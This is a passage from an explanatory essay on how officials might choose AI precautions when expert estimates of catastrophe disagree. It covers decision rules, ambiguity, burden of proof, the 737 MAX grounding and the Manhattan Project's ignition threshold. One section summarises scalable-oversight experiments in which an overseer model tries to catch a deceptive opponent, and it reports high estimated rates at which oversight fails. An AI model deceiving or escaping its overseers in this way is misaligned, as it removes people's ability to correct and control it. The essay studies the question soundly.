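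Selection can also push estimates down. Someone who believes that advanced AI will probably kill everyone has a strong reason not to build it, so the people who stay at AI companies may be less worried than those who considered joining or who left, as Coxon did. Employees also have salaries and shares that are easier to enjoy if they believe the risk is low. Superforecasters earned their title on questions that mostly resolved within a year or two, where expecting little change is usually right. If an unprecedented event is coming, that habit would lead them to underestimate the chance of it.

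Nobody knows how large these biases are, but we can calculate how much discounting for them would change the average. Suppose an official suspects that the concerned group is badly skewed and gives it a quarter of the weight instead of half. The weighted average of 20% and 0.12% falls from 10.1% to 5.1%. To bring it below 1%, the official would have to give the concerned group less than 4.5% of the weight, which means being more than 95% sure that the sceptics should be believed.

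## Choosing a precaution when the probability is disputed

An official can sometimes decide well without settling the probability, because knowing whether it is above or below a threshold may be enough. Suppose an AI catastrophe would cause 100 units of loss, and a precaution would cause 1 unit of loss but halve the chance of the catastrophe. The concerned group puts the chance without the precaution at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. The loss figures are only illustrative, but they show where the usual decision rules give different answers.

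### The break-even probability

If a precaution costs 1 and halves the probability p of losing 100, the expected loss is 100p without it and 1 + 50p with it. These are equal when 50p = 1, so the break-even probability is 2%, and the precaution is worth its cost if p is higher. In general, a precaution that costs c and removes a fraction r of the risk of losing L has a break-even probability of c/(rL).

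The precaution reduces the expected loss from 20 to 11 if the probability is 20%, but raises it from 0.12 to 1.06 if the probability is 0.12%. If the two groups had said 5% and 60% instead, their estimates would still have differed by a factor of twelve, but both groups would have recommended the precaution.

People who quote a p(doom) rarely compare it with a break-even probability. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* mentions Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who considered herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. That is more than seven times the break-even probability in the example above. Whether 15% is low depends on what a government could do about the risk and how much that would cost.

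### What the rules recommend

The estimates of 20% and 0.12% fall on opposite sides of 2%, so the official needs a rule. One option is to pool the estimates and minimise the expected loss. Other rules use the separate estimates:

- Maximin chooses the option whose worst case is least bad. The worst case here is the expected loss if the concerned group is right.
- Minimax regret looks at how much worse each option could turn out than the best alternative, and chooses the option for which that gap is smallest.
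- The Hurwicz rule, named after the economist Leonid Hurwicz, gives a fixed weight to the worst case and the remaining weight to the best case.
- Permissive rules for imprecise credences forbid an option only if some other option is better on every estimate in the range.

The table gives regrets in the minimax regret row and expected losses in the others.

| Rule | Without the precaution | With the precaution | Recommendation |
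|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value, using the average (10.1%) | 10.06 | 6.03 | Take it |
| Expected value, using the odds rule (1.7%) | 1.70 | 1.85 | Don't take it |
| Maximin | 20 | 11 | Take it |
| Minimax regret | 9 | 0.94 | Take it |
| Hurwicz, 9.5% weight on the worst case | 2.0 | 2.0 | Tie; take it if the weight is any higher |
| Permissive rule | 0.12 to 20 | 1.06 to 11 | Either |

Under most of these rules, the precaution is the better choice, partly because it costs only 1. If it cost 6, it would still be the better choice under maximin, but not under averaging or minimax regret.

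The 9.5% in the Hurwicz row is also the credence the official would need to give the concerned group for a weighted average of the two estimates to reach 2%. The arithmetic is the same, but a credence is a belief, while a Hurwicz weight is a chosen degree of pessimism. Someone who sees only the official's decisions may be unable to tell which one the official is using. Machina and Siniscalchi (2013) similarly point out in *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion* that under rules of this kind, a moderate pessimist with a wide range of probabilities can make the same choices as a complete pessimist with a narrower range.

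Maximin favours the precaution only because the table uses expected losses. It would reject the precaution if applied to final outcomes, because the worst outcome with the precaution is a loss of 101 (a catastrophe after spending 1), while the worst outcome without it is a loss of 100. That version of the rule supports a precaution only if it rules out the catastrophe completely, and no measure proposed for AI could guarantee that.

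### Ellsberg's urns

Maximin in effect treats the more alarming expert as correct. Many people also lean toward the more pessimistic estimate when they don't know the odds, and Ellsberg (1961) argued in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* that they can do so deliberately and consistently.

Daniel Ellsberg imagined an urn containing 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown mixture. You choose between a ticket that pays $100 if a ball drawn at random is red and one that pays $100 if it is black. Most people choose red. Then you choose between a ticket that pays $100 on red or yellow and one that pays $100 on black or yellow. Most people choose black or yellow.

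No single set of probabilities fits both choices. Someone who prefers to bet on red over black seems to think red is more likely. The second pair of tickets only adds yellow as a winning color to each ticket in the first pair, so the same person should prefer red or yellow to black or yellow. The popular tickets both have known chances of winning, one third for red and two thirds for black or yellow. The black ticket's chance of winning could be anything from zero to two thirds.

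Ellsberg called this kind of uncertainty ambiguity. It depends on how much information people have about the probabilities, how reliable that information is and whether it is consistent, so disagreement as wide as that among AI experts is a clear source of ambiguity. Ellsberg tested his urn problems on some of the leading theorists of the day. The economist Paul Samuelson chose as the standard theory requires. The statistician Leonard Savage made the choices that violate his own axioms and, by Ellsberg's account, stood by those choices after thinking them over. A minority of people preferred the unknown odds, and Ellsberg thought they were no less reasonable.

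Ellsberg proposed starting from a best estimate, deciding how much confidence to place in it, and giving the rest of the weight to the worst case. Suppose an official's best estimate is the odds rule's 1.7%, which is too low to justify the precaution by itself. Under Ellsberg's rule, the official should still take the precaution unless their confidence in the 1.7% is above about 98%.

### Two later models

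*Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1989) gave the pessimistic rule its standard form, which ranks options by their lowest expected utility over a set of probabilities. Under this rule, the red ticket in the urn example is worth $33 and the black ticket is worth nothing, because there may be no black balls. The red-or-yellow ticket is also worth $33, because all 60 unknown balls may be black, and the black-or-yellow ticket is worth $67. Most people choose the higher-valued ticket in each pair.

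Gilboa and Schmeidler derived the rule from assumptions about preferences, including that people like to hedge. A maxmin decision maker values a $50 ticket on black or on yellow alone at nothing, because in the worst case it has no chance of winning. Holding both tickets gives a known two-thirds chance of $50, so the same person values the pair at $33.

The rule is extreme because it ignores every probability except the worst. In *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005) have the decision maker judge how likely each probability is to be correct. The decision maker then calculates an option's expected utility under each probability, applies a curved function that makes bad results count for more, and averages the results using those judgments as weights.

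Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that all 60 unknown balls are black and a 50% chance that none are. Your average chance of winning with the black ticket is then one third, the same as with the red one. If the curved function is the square root, the red ticket scores √(1/3), or 0.58, and the black ticket scores half of √(2/3), or 0.41, so you choose red.

An official could apply the smooth model to AI by averaging the squares of the expected losses, so that a loss of 20 counts four times as much as a loss of 10. The precaution would then be worth taking for anyone who gives the concerned group more than about a 0.4% chance of being right, compared with 9.5% without squaring. The model separates the official's doubt about the experts from the official's aversion to that doubt. Klibanoff and colleagues show that as this aversion grows without limit, the model approaches Gilboa and Schmeidler's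 rule.

### Is it a mistake to dislike unknown odds?

Howard Raiffa, one of the theorists Ellsberg tested, argued that it is a mistake to pay to avoid unknown odds. Suppose one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. You win $100 if you name the colour of the ball you draw. Most people prefer the known urn. But you could draw from the unknown urn and toss a fair coin to decide which colour to name, which gives you exactly a 50% chance whatever the mixture. Anyone who would pay $5 to use the known urn is therefore wasting $5. This method doesn't work for AI, because nobody can toss a coin to decide whether a catastrophe would benefit or harm them.

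Al-Najjar and Weinstein object more broadly in *The ambiguity aversion literature* that if Ellsberg's choices are rational, then so is behaviour that most economists find absurd, such as letting money already lost affect a decision or turning down free information. Siniscalchi replies in *Two out of three ain't bad* that such behaviour comes from a trade-off, because information is still valuable to people who dislike ambiguity but may also make them abandon a plan that they now think is best. The person who would pay a friend not to say whether the coin and the toothpaste match is protecting a bet from such a change of plan. That makes the behaviour understandable, but a government that refused to hear new evidence about AI in order to stick to its plan would be hard to defend.

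Frank Knight thought his distinction between risk and uncertainty made no difference to how people act in a single case. Machina and Siniscalchi quote him as saying that someone who has only an estimate regards it like any other probability. The one-flight argument for averaging supports him, at least for an official who can say how likely each group is to be right.

Many officials would have no idea whether to give the concerned group's estimate a weight of 50%, 20% or 5%. Leaning towards the worse estimate isn't an arithmetic error for them, because they don't yet have weights to calculate with. Still, ambiguity seems an odd reason to be cautious about extinction. If new research led all the experts to agree on 1.5%, which is below break-even, an official whose caution rested on ambiguity would drop the precaution, but most people who worry about extinction would still be worried.

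*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) separates dislike of ambiguity from what it calls risk-avoidance, which is giving more weight to bad outcomes even when the probabilities are known, and argues that risk-avoidance is the better basis for precaution. In *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change* (2019), Buchak illustrates risk-avoidance with a choice of career. Law school offers a 99% chance of a life worth 1, and music school a 10% chance of a life worth 10. Failure in either is worth 0. Music school has the slightly higher expected value, 1 against 0.99. A risk-avoidant person may instead weight the better outcome by the square of its probability, which gives law school a value of 0.98 and music school only 0.1. Buchak thinks both ways of choosing are reasonable.

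If the official uses the same squared weights, the break-even probability for the precaution falls from 2% to about 1%. The official would then take the precaution at 1.7%, the probability given by the odds rule, and also if every expert agreed on 1.5%. The official would still refuse it at the sceptics' 0.12%, because being cautious in this way means considering the cost of the precaution as well as the size of the disaster.

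Buchak also argues that when you choose for other people and don't know how they feel about risk, you should assume they are as cautious as a reasonable person could be, even though you may take a long shot with your own career. She applies this to future generations and the climate. It applies at least as well to AI, where a few companies and governments may take a gamble for everyone. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, think these decision-makers are likely to be exceptionally willing to accept existential risk. However, Buchak's principle doesn't specify how cautious a reasonable person can be, and the squared weights are only an example.

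### When maximin makes sense

Paying attention only to the worst case has defenders too, at least in special circumstances. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls said maximin is plausible when three conditions hold:

- People have no reliable way to judge the probabilities.
- They care little about anything they could gain beyond what the cautious choice secures.
- The other choices could lead to results they could hardly accept.

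Stephen Gardiner built on Rawls's conditions in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006). The precautionary principle is the idea, common in environmental law, that governments needn't wait for proof of harm before acting. Under its weaker form, lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for putting off precautions. The 1992 Rio Declaration limits this to cost-effective measures, so its version is compatible with a break-even calculation. The stronger form treats uncertainty about a serious harm as a reason for taking precautions. Critics complain that this form is vague and ignores what precautions cost. Gardiner responds by applying it only where Rawls's conditions hold and the threat is realistic.

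The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that the strong form of the precautionary principle forbids everything, since regulation has dangers of its own. He also objects that the condition about gains makes Gardiner's narrower version almost trivial, because people don't need a principle to decide to avoid a catastrophe when they lose nothing they care about by avoiding it.

The AI case clearly meets the condition about unacceptable results, at least for extinction. But in Rawls's argument the cautious choice secures a tolerable minimum, whereas the precaution here still leaves a 10% risk by the concerned group's estimate. Only giving up advanced AI everywhere and permanently would come close to securing such a minimum against the risk from AI.

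The condition about probabilities also seems to hold, since estimates range from 0.01% to 99%. But it is in some tension with Gardiner's demand that the threat be realistic, because telling a realistic threat from a fantasy requires some knowledge of how likely it is. Hopster writes that everyone who works on the precautionary principle seems to accept that demand. AI would meet it on most readings, since about half of the researchers in AI Impacts' latest survey gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment. Narayanan and Kapoor wouldn't accept the survey as evidence that the threat is realistic, because they think such surveys measure only how much the respondents worry.

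The condition about gains is the most doubtful. In Growiec and Prettner's model, whether it holds depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks. They measure consumption as a multiple of the least a person needs to survive. In one of their more cautious versions, the well-being of someone who consumes C is 1 − 1/C. A person living at ten times subsistence is at 0.9, and unlimited wealth could raise them only to 1, a gain of 11%. On that view, people should care little about what AI might add. If well-being instead follows the logarithm of consumption, a thousandfold rise in consumption would make the same person four times as well off, and a gamble on AI looks much more attractive.

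Growiec and Prettner prefer the cautious kind of model, in which a planner might give up transformative AI altogether if nobody could remove the extinction risk. They also warn that assumptions taken from individual behaviour may not suit a risk to all of humanity. The gains from AI might also go beyond more consumption. For a person dying of a disease that AI could help cure, the cure is as basic a need as any Rawls had in mind.

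So maximin is easier to defend for precautions that would leave most of AI's benefits intact than for giving up AI. But nearly any rule would justify a precaution that sacrifices little enough, which is Sunstein's point about triviality. *There is no core to precaution* questions whether a single rule could capture precaution, and argues that a handful of practices from navigation fit people's intuitions better than Gardiner's principle does.

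### When even the lowest estimate is enough

An official doesn't have to decide which experts are right if the precaution is worth its cost even at the lowest estimate that anyone credible gives. The precaution is then the right choice under every rule in the table. At the sceptics' estimate of 0.12%, halving the risk is worth 0.06, so both groups should accept a precaution that costs 0.05.

This argument can justify substantial spending. LeCun's upper limit of 0.01% implies 800,000 expected deaths. A research programme that removed a hundredth of the risk would save an expected 8,000 lives. If each life is valued at $1 million, much less than American regulators use, the programme would be worth $8 billion. Growiec and Prettner also conclude that even a low probability of catastrophe justifies substantial investment in AI safety.

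The weak point in the calculation is the assumption that the research programme would remove a hundredth of the risk. Nobody has measured how much such a programme reduces the risk of an AI catastrophe, and estimates would probably vary as much as those of the risk itself. If the programme removed only a millionth of the risk, it would be worth $800,000. The calculation therefore needs the lowest credible estimate of how much the precaution would help, as well as the lowest credible estimate of the danger.

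The argument also fails when an estimate is below the break-even probability. If the precaution has a cost of 1, the sceptics should refuse it on their own estimate, and it isn't reckless or illogical for them to do so. They might still reconsider how much is at stake. Growiec and Prettner discount future well-being at rates from 0.2% to 5% a year. If well-being stays constant, the endless future is worth as much as 20 years of the present at 5%, and as much as 500 years at 0.2%. If the loss from a catastrophe is 100 at the 5% rate, it is 2,500 at the 0.2% rate, and the break-even probability falls from 2% to 0.08%. The sceptics should then take the precaution, even though their estimate of the probability hasn't changed.

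The argument also doesn't bind someone who refuses to estimate the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor give no probability that others could multiply by eight billion lives. They want governments to choose policies that suit a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. But an official who gives no estimate must still decide whether to take the precaution, and one who turns it down acts the same way as someone who puts the risk below 2%.

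If the stakes are large enough, the argument supports too many conclusions. Narayanan and Kapoor compare it to Pascal's wager, in which any chance that God exists, however small, outweighs every earthly loss because heaven is infinitely good. Suppose a catastrophe would prevent the lives of a million billion future people. A one-in-a-billion chance of it is then an expected loss of a million lives, and almost no precaution is too expensive. But the same reasoning would support a precaution against every other imaginable disaster with a one-in-a-billion chance. It would also support doing nothing if there is an equally small chance that the precaution causes the disaster.

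It would be unfair to dismiss an argument based on the sceptics' own estimate of 0.12% as a Pascal's wager. That is about half the chance that an American home has a reported fire in a given year, a risk people install smoke alarms to guard against. If the argument counts only people alive today, it doesn't depend on infinite or astronomical stakes.

### When the precaution has risks of its own

A precaution can do harm as well as cost money. Narayanan and Kapoor think that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. A restriction might, for instance, push research into countries with weaker rules or leave the most capable systems with a few companies that outsiders can't inspect. These effects are as hard to estimate as the risk from AI.

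Suppose the official also takes seriously a critic who puts the risk at 20% and thinks the precaution would raise it by half, to 30%. The worst-case expected loss is now 31 with the precaution and still 20 without it, so an official following maximin rejects the precaution. Then a fourth expert puts the risk at 40% and says the precaution would halve it. The worst case without the precaution rises to 40, while the worst case with it stays at 31, so the official adopts it again.

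Maximin's answer therefore depends on the most pessimistic view anyone has put forward about each option. If one expert thinks catastrophe is almost certain with the precaution and another thinks it is almost certain without it, both worst-case probabilities are close to 100 percent, and maximin gives almost no basis for choosing between the options. It also judges each option by a different expert's view, so the official relies on two views that can't both be true. Sunstein's objection that the precautionary principle forbids everything applies fully here. Gardiner's requirement that threats be realistic might exclude a few of the stranger views, provided the official applies it as strictly to the dangers of AI as to the dangers of restricting it.

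Expected value gives an answer, but calculating it requires another disputed number, the probability that the precaution will help. Suppose the risk is the average, 10.06%, and the precaution will either halve it or raise it by half. The precaution is then worth its cost only if the official is at least 60% sure that it will help. If the risk were 2%, the official would have to be certain.

One way to choose despite the dispute is to prefer, as Narayanan and Kapoor do, policies that help even if the risk is negligible. Better protection against cyberattacks, for example, would be worthwhile even if no AI ever escaped human control. A reader of their essay asked whether policies shouldn't also do some good if the risk is high. To see why that matters in our example, suppose a policy costs nothing and removes a tenth of the risk. It is better than doing nothing, whichever estimate is right.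 But if the concerned group is right, an official who adopts only this policy has an expected loss of 18, compared with 11 under the original precaution (assuming it works as hoped). An official who did so to avoid the dispute about restrictions would therefore be relying on the low estimate.

### What it is worth to find out

The official could first pay for research to find out which group is right. If the official gives each group a 50% chance of being right, the best choice without research is the precaution, with an expected loss of 6.03. After a perfect study, the official would take the precaution only if the probability turned out to be 20%. Before the study's cost, the expected loss would be the average of 11 (with the precaution) and 0.12 (without it), or 5.56. The study is therefore worth up to 0.47, nearly half the price of the precaution.

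The study has this value only because the groups disagree about what to do. If their estimates were 5% and 20%, the study would be worth nothing, since the official would take the precaution whatever the result. It is worth most, about 0.85, to an official who thinks there is a 9.5% chance that the concerned group is right and can't decide whether to take the precaution.

An imperfect study may not affect the decision. Suppose a study identifies the right group four times out of five. An official who initially gave each group a 50% chance of being right would still give the concerned group a 20% chance after the study favoured the sceptics. The average risk would be 4.1%, so the official would take the precaution whatever the study found. The study would have to be right more than about 90% of the time for a reassuring result to change the decision.

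An official using maximin would pay nothing for even a perfect study, because the worst case is an expected loss of 11 with or without it. An official using minimax regret would pay up to 0.94. Maximin gives the study no value, and this is the strongest practical objection to using it here, because the less people know about a risk, the more they might gain from research.

The precaution may also become less effective while the official waits for research. Suppose it would remove 50% of the risk now but only 25% by the time the study is finished. Waiting for a perfect answer would then have an expected loss of 8.06, which is more than the expected loss from acting now. Waiting makes sense only if the delayed precaution would still remove at least 45% of the risk.

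An official who takes a reversible precaution can act before the evidence arrives and still respond to it afterwards. If the official takes the precaution now and can recover half its cost should a perfect study later show that the sceptics are right, the expected loss is 5.81, a little lower than for a precaution that nobody can cancel. A company can release a delayed model later, but it can't recall copies of a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) once it has published them. A long delay isn't fully reversible either, because ending it can't help patients who died waiting for a treatment, and a less careful competitor may have taken the lead.

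Disagreement is therefore a stronger reason to do research when useful evidence can arrive in time. Uneventful years and further argument are unlikely to change estimates of AI risk much. The sceptics in the 2023 study expected a real demonstration of dangerous abilities to change estimates more, so tests for those abilities are a better use of money than another survey. But a test can help only if people run it before they build a system they can't shut down and have already decided how to respond to a bad result.

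## Who has to prove what when no probability is agreed

Before a new airliner can carry passengers, its manufacturer has to persuade a regulator that it meets the safety rules, largely through analysis, tests of parts and the record of earlier models. So passengers don't have to judge between engineers who disagree about the chance of a crash.

In legal terms, the manufacturer bears the burden of proof, which means it loses if the evidence is inconclusive. In a criminal trial the prosecution bears it, so jurors who are unsure of the defendant's guilt should acquit. The burden matters little when the evidence is strong, but it may decide the question when estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe run from 0.01% to 99%. In that case, a government that requires proof of danger before restricting AI will do nothing, while one that requires proof of safety before allowing AI will stop it.

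### The Boeing 737 MAX

Even in aviation, the burden of proof can shift once an aircraft is in service. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. The Columbian reports that Boeing's engineers did most of the work of proving that it met the rules. AVweb's *OIG 737 MAX Audit Finds FAA Process Issues* reports that government auditors later found that the FAA hadn't fully understood Boeing's safety assessments of a system called MCAS until after the first crash.

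MCAS automatically pushed the aircraft's nose down when a single sensor indicated that the nose was too high. Boeing expected the pilots to step in if that sensor failed. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot faced this failure in a simulator and took more than ten seconds to respond, although FAA guidance allows four. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report* found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about this result.

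Lion Air flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. On 7 November, according to FlightGlobal, the FAA issued a directive reminding pilots what to do if MCAS, the plane's automated flight-control system, activated wrongly. On 3 December, FAA engineers estimated that even with this reminder, the MAX would have more than 15 further fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime, killing over 2,900 people, if Boeing left MCAS unchanged. They assumed a fleet of 4,800 aircraft. The House committee gives the fleet's lifetime as 30 years, which means about one crash every two years. *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (Marco News, 2019) gives it as 45 years, or about one crash every three years.

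The FAA let the MAX keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software, which the agency expected to be ready by July 2019. The danger over a few months may have looked small. Spread over 30 years, the estimate works out to about one crash per 9,400 aircraft-years. Between 240 and 387 MAXs were flying over the next nineteen weeks, so at that rate the chance of another crash in that time was a little over 1%.

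But the engineers had assumed that only one pilot in a hundred would fail to react properly. Shepardson reports that the Transportation Department's inspector general later criticised the FAA for lacking measured data on how pilots react to unusual situations. If half the pilots would have failed, and the rest of the estimate was right, the expected number of crashes was about 770 and the chance of a crash within nineteen weeks was about 45%. The estimate therefore depended more on a judgement about pilots than on any of the quantities that had been counted.

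Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, nineteen weeks after the Lion Air crash, killing all 157 people on board. Before anyone knew the cause, regulators had to decide whether to ground the MAX.

| Date | Regulator | Decision | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 March | FAA | Keep flying | It had no data from which to draw conclusions |
| 12 March | British Civil Aviation Authority | Ban the MAX | It had no information from the flight recorders |
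| 12 March | European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) | Suspend flights | The two crashes might have had similar causes |
| 12 March, evening | FAA | Keep flying | Its review had found no systemic performance problems |
| 13 March | FAA | Ground the MAX | New evidence from the crash site and satellite data |

The FAA and the British regulator drew opposite conclusions about the MAX from the same lack of data. The British called their ban "precautionary" (Katz, Jasper and García Pérez, 2019). The European regulator, EASA, explained in *Safety Directive 2019-01* (2019) that it could not exclude similar causes "at this early stage". The acting head of the FAA said on the evening of 12 March that no other regulator had given him data that would justify grounding the aircraft. Until 2017 Boeing had to convince the FAA that the MAX was safe, but by then the burden of proof had shifted to anyone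 who wanted it grounded.

The FAA changed its position the next day because of new evidence. Boeing showed officials the two aircraft's flight paths overlaid, and a part that investigators had found in the wreckage showed that the wing flaps were up, the position in which MCAS operates. The FAA announced the grounding at 3 p.m. in Washington, exactly 24 hours after EASA's suspension took effect.

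NBC San Diego reports that individual FAA engineers in Seattle had recommended grounding the MAX earlier. One had preliminarily estimated a 25% chance of another accident within 60 days. The December estimate implies a chance of about 0.7% over the same period for a fleet of 387 aircraft. Some news reports suggested that managers overruled the engineers, but AVweb's *DOT’s Third FAA Review Suggests ‘Lessons Learned’ From 737 Max* quotes the inspector general's milder account that officials were struggling to interpret raw flight data and wanted better data before deciding.

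Wanting better data was a good reason not to name a cause, but a poor reason to keep the aircraft in the air while they waited. A few days' unnecessary grounding would have meant cancelled flights, and a third crash could have killed another 150 people. (The grounding actually lasted about twenty months in the United States, partly because engineers found further faults.)

The MAX also suggests that putting the burden of proof on the maker is not enough. After the Lion Air crash, FAA officials reviewed the approval of MCAS and concluded, in a draft dated 8 February 2019, that Boeing had broken no rules, so the company had formally met its burden. But Boeing knew far more about the system than the people checking it, as AI developers usually do about their models.

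### A justification that citizens can check

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on people who want to restrict AI. They start from the liberal democratic principle that the state shouldn't limit anyone's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that wants to stop companies from releasing their models for anyone to download has to justify this to the people who would lose by it. If it cites a 10% risk of extinction and nobody can say where that figure comes from, those people can't check the justification.

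Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the burden of evidence is "asymmetric", meaning that advocates of restriction must defend their estimates and answer the charge that these are too high. Their essay doesn't examine whether forecasters might also underestimate the risk, because nobody is currently using a low estimate to restrict anyone's freedom. They also don't object to companies consulting such forecasts for their own decisions. In the preface to the version republished on Normal Tech, they add that they only want to warn the policymakers who hear these probabilities, not to make safety advocates stop quoting them.

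Political philosophers call this requirement public justification, a principle closely associated with John Rawls's *Political Liberalism* (1993). It is appealing because governments have often used frightening, uncheckable claims to take away people's freedom. It is harder to apply to a company whose product might kill people who never agreed to the risk, because many reasonable people also reject the belief that AI is safe enough to build. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that a state coerces people when it bans something but not when it permits it. That difference is real, but few people would accept it as a reason to let an untested airliner fly over their house.

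A government may also be able to justify a safety rule without estimating the probability of harm. In 1937 a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide, which contained a poisonous solvent, killed more than 100 Americans. The next year Congress required manufacturers to show that new drugs were safe before selling them, so officials don't have to prove that a new drug is probably dangerous. But the deaths gave the law a justification that any citizen could check. An advocate of similar rules for AI can point to the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, though it supports rules about containing AI agents much better than it supports a claim about extinction.

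In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick, a philosopher who thought the state should do very little, argued that a community could forbid activities that might seriously harm other people, but that it should compensate those the ban put at a disadvantage. This would partly answer Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint that restrictions burden some people more than others, though a government would still need a way to decide which activities are risky enough to forbid.

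### Making the developer state the risk

The opposite view is that whoever creates a hazard has to show that it is small. *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in December 2025, argues for this view from oil industry practice. MIRI has warned about superintelligence for decades. The essay's author, who speaks only for themselves, used to assess risks at ExxonMobil.

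Risk assessors there sorted hazards by severity and yearly probability, usually to the nearest factor of ten. They then told managers how large the risk was without precautions, which precautions they proposed, and how much risk would remain (the residual risk). The engineer says that well-run American companies routinely accept about a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that a single hazard kills one person. They may tolerate a higher risk for a while if repairs are scheduled, but they will shut a plant down if the risk is high enough and they can't reduce it.

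The engineer knows of no major AI company that has published an estimate of its residual risk, and argues that companies whose work endangers everyone owe the public one. The best reason to require it from developers is that they know the most about their systems, choose how to build them and collect the profits. Outsiders can't inspect most of the evidence, so requiring them to prove the danger rewards a company for hiding that evidence.

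Yet the engineer concedes in the same essay that traditional risk assessment mostly fails for AI smarter than people. The essay's own figures are rough guesses that no refinery would accept as a measurement of its residual risk. The engineer takes a starting risk of 5% to 10% from a survey of AI researchers, then guesses that an international ban on superintelligence would reduce it by a factor of ten to a hundred and that a massive research effort would reduce it by another factor of ten. Together, these would reduce a 5% risk to between 0.005% and 0.05%.

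A project can also have a strict safety limit without strong evidence that it meets it. *We Know What It Looks Like When a Problem Is Being Treated*, on the companion website to *If Anyone Builds It*, a book by two MIRI researchers, compares AI companies unfavourably with NASA, which allows at most a 1 in 270 chance that a mission kills its crew. The reliability engineer cites the same limit but adds that the actual failure rate for crewed launches is closer to 1%. The limit is still useful because it makes engineers look for dangers and argue about them, but NASA hasn't shown that its crews face a risk that low.

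### Where three in a million came from

Both MIRI's engineer and the book's website use a stricter threshold from the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. Some of its physicists worried that the heat of an explosion might start nuclear fusion in the air's nitrogen and burn the whole atmosphere. According to *If Anyone Builds It*, the physicist Arthur Compton decided, before anyone did the calculations, to leave the project if the probability of this was above three in a million. That threshold is almost 17,000 times lower than 5%.

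In his memoir, *Atomic Quest* (1956), Compton recalls agreeing with Robert Oppenheimer in the summer of 1942 that nobody must make the bombs unless Oppenheimer's team firmly concluded that they couldn't ignite the air or the sea. The memoir gives no probability. The figure of about three in a million comes from a magazine article that the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959, after interviewing him. In her account, Compton would have stopped if the chance had been higher than that, and the calculated chance turned out to be slightly lower.

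That would be a remarkable coincidence, and it doesn't fit the physicists' calculations. In a 1946 report, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller compared the energy that fusing nitrogen would release with the energy the hot gas would lose as radiation. The losses were always greater, so the reaction would die out. They had calculated a margin of safety rather than a probability. Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, rejected the story when another writer revived it in the 1970s, saying that igniting the atmosphere wasn't a matter of probabilities because it was impossible.

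Buck may have misunderstood Compton, or Compton may have offered a figure to convey how sure he had needed to be. Nobody seems to have found a document from the 1940s that settles the question. Either way, the three-in-a-million figure is weak evidence of what the Manhattan Project required. The condition in the memoir is better documented and arguably stricter, because it called for an argument that other physicists could check.

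Even such an argument can be wrong. Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb the United States tested in 1954, released about two and a half times the energy its designers had predicted, because they had overlooked a reaction in one form of lithium. The atmospheric calculation was simpler and had a margin for error. Still, physicists who could make the Castle Bravo mistake shouldn't have claimed that their chance of being wrong was less than three in a million.

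### The Compton constant

In 2025 the physicist Max Tegmark and three colleagues at MIT proposed that AI companies calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that people will lose control of a highly advanced AI. Tegmark told the *Guardian* that it wasn't enough for companies to say they felt good about their systems, and that they had to work out the percentage. (The newspaper gave Compton's threshold as one in three million, which is nine times lower than Buck's figure.)

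Their paper, *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, reports on games between AI models of different abilities, in which an overseer tries to catch or resist a deceptive opponent. They measured ability with Elo ratings, the system used in chess, where a player 400 points ahead is expected to take about 91% of the points. They then calculated how often oversight would succeed if a trusted system supervised a somewhat stronger one, which supervised a stronger one still, and so on up to a system 400 points above the first. The calculated success rate was 51.7% for debates and 9.4% for a war game.

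Anyone can repeat these experiments, but most estimates of p(doom) don't come from a procedure that others can repeat. However, the estimated chance that oversight fails is 48% based on the debates and 91% based on the war game, and no one has shown that either resembles controlling a superintelligent system. Tegmark's own figure is above 90%. Choosing a game raises the reference class problem again, because a company that disliked Tegmark's figure could presumably find a game that gave a lower one.

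A legal duty to publish a number would strengthen the temptation to produce one without good evidence. Before *Challenger*, NASA's managers put the Shuttle's risk at 1 in 100,000, and that figure did more harm than admitting they had none would have done. If companies honestly say that they can't calculate the risk, a rule that forbids training without a calculation becomes a ban on training. Some of the rule's supporters would be happy with that. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* states that nobody is now in a position to build superintelligence safely. People who believe this should argue for a ban directly, so that the public can weigh what it would lose.

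Narayanan and Kapoor's requirement has the opposite problem. If no method can justify an estimate of the risk, advocates of restriction can never meet their burden of proof, and companies may build whatever they like until something goes badly wrong. When neither side can produce a probability, requiring one from either side decides the matter against that side in advance.

Andrew Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, accepts that expert guesses may be the best evidence available but points out that policymakers don't have to ask for them as probabilities. It may be better to ask which assumptions a safety claim depends on, for example, or what test result would make a company stop.

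### What insurers do

Insurers have to quote a price or refuse to sell, even when experts disagree. For *Insurer Ambiguity and Market Failure* (1993), Howard Kunreuther, Robin Hogarth and Jacqueline Meszaros asked professional underwriters what they would charge to insure against events such as an earthquake. When experts disagreed widely about the probability and could give only a range for the loss, the underwriters charged between 1.43 and 1.77 times as much as when experts agreed on both.

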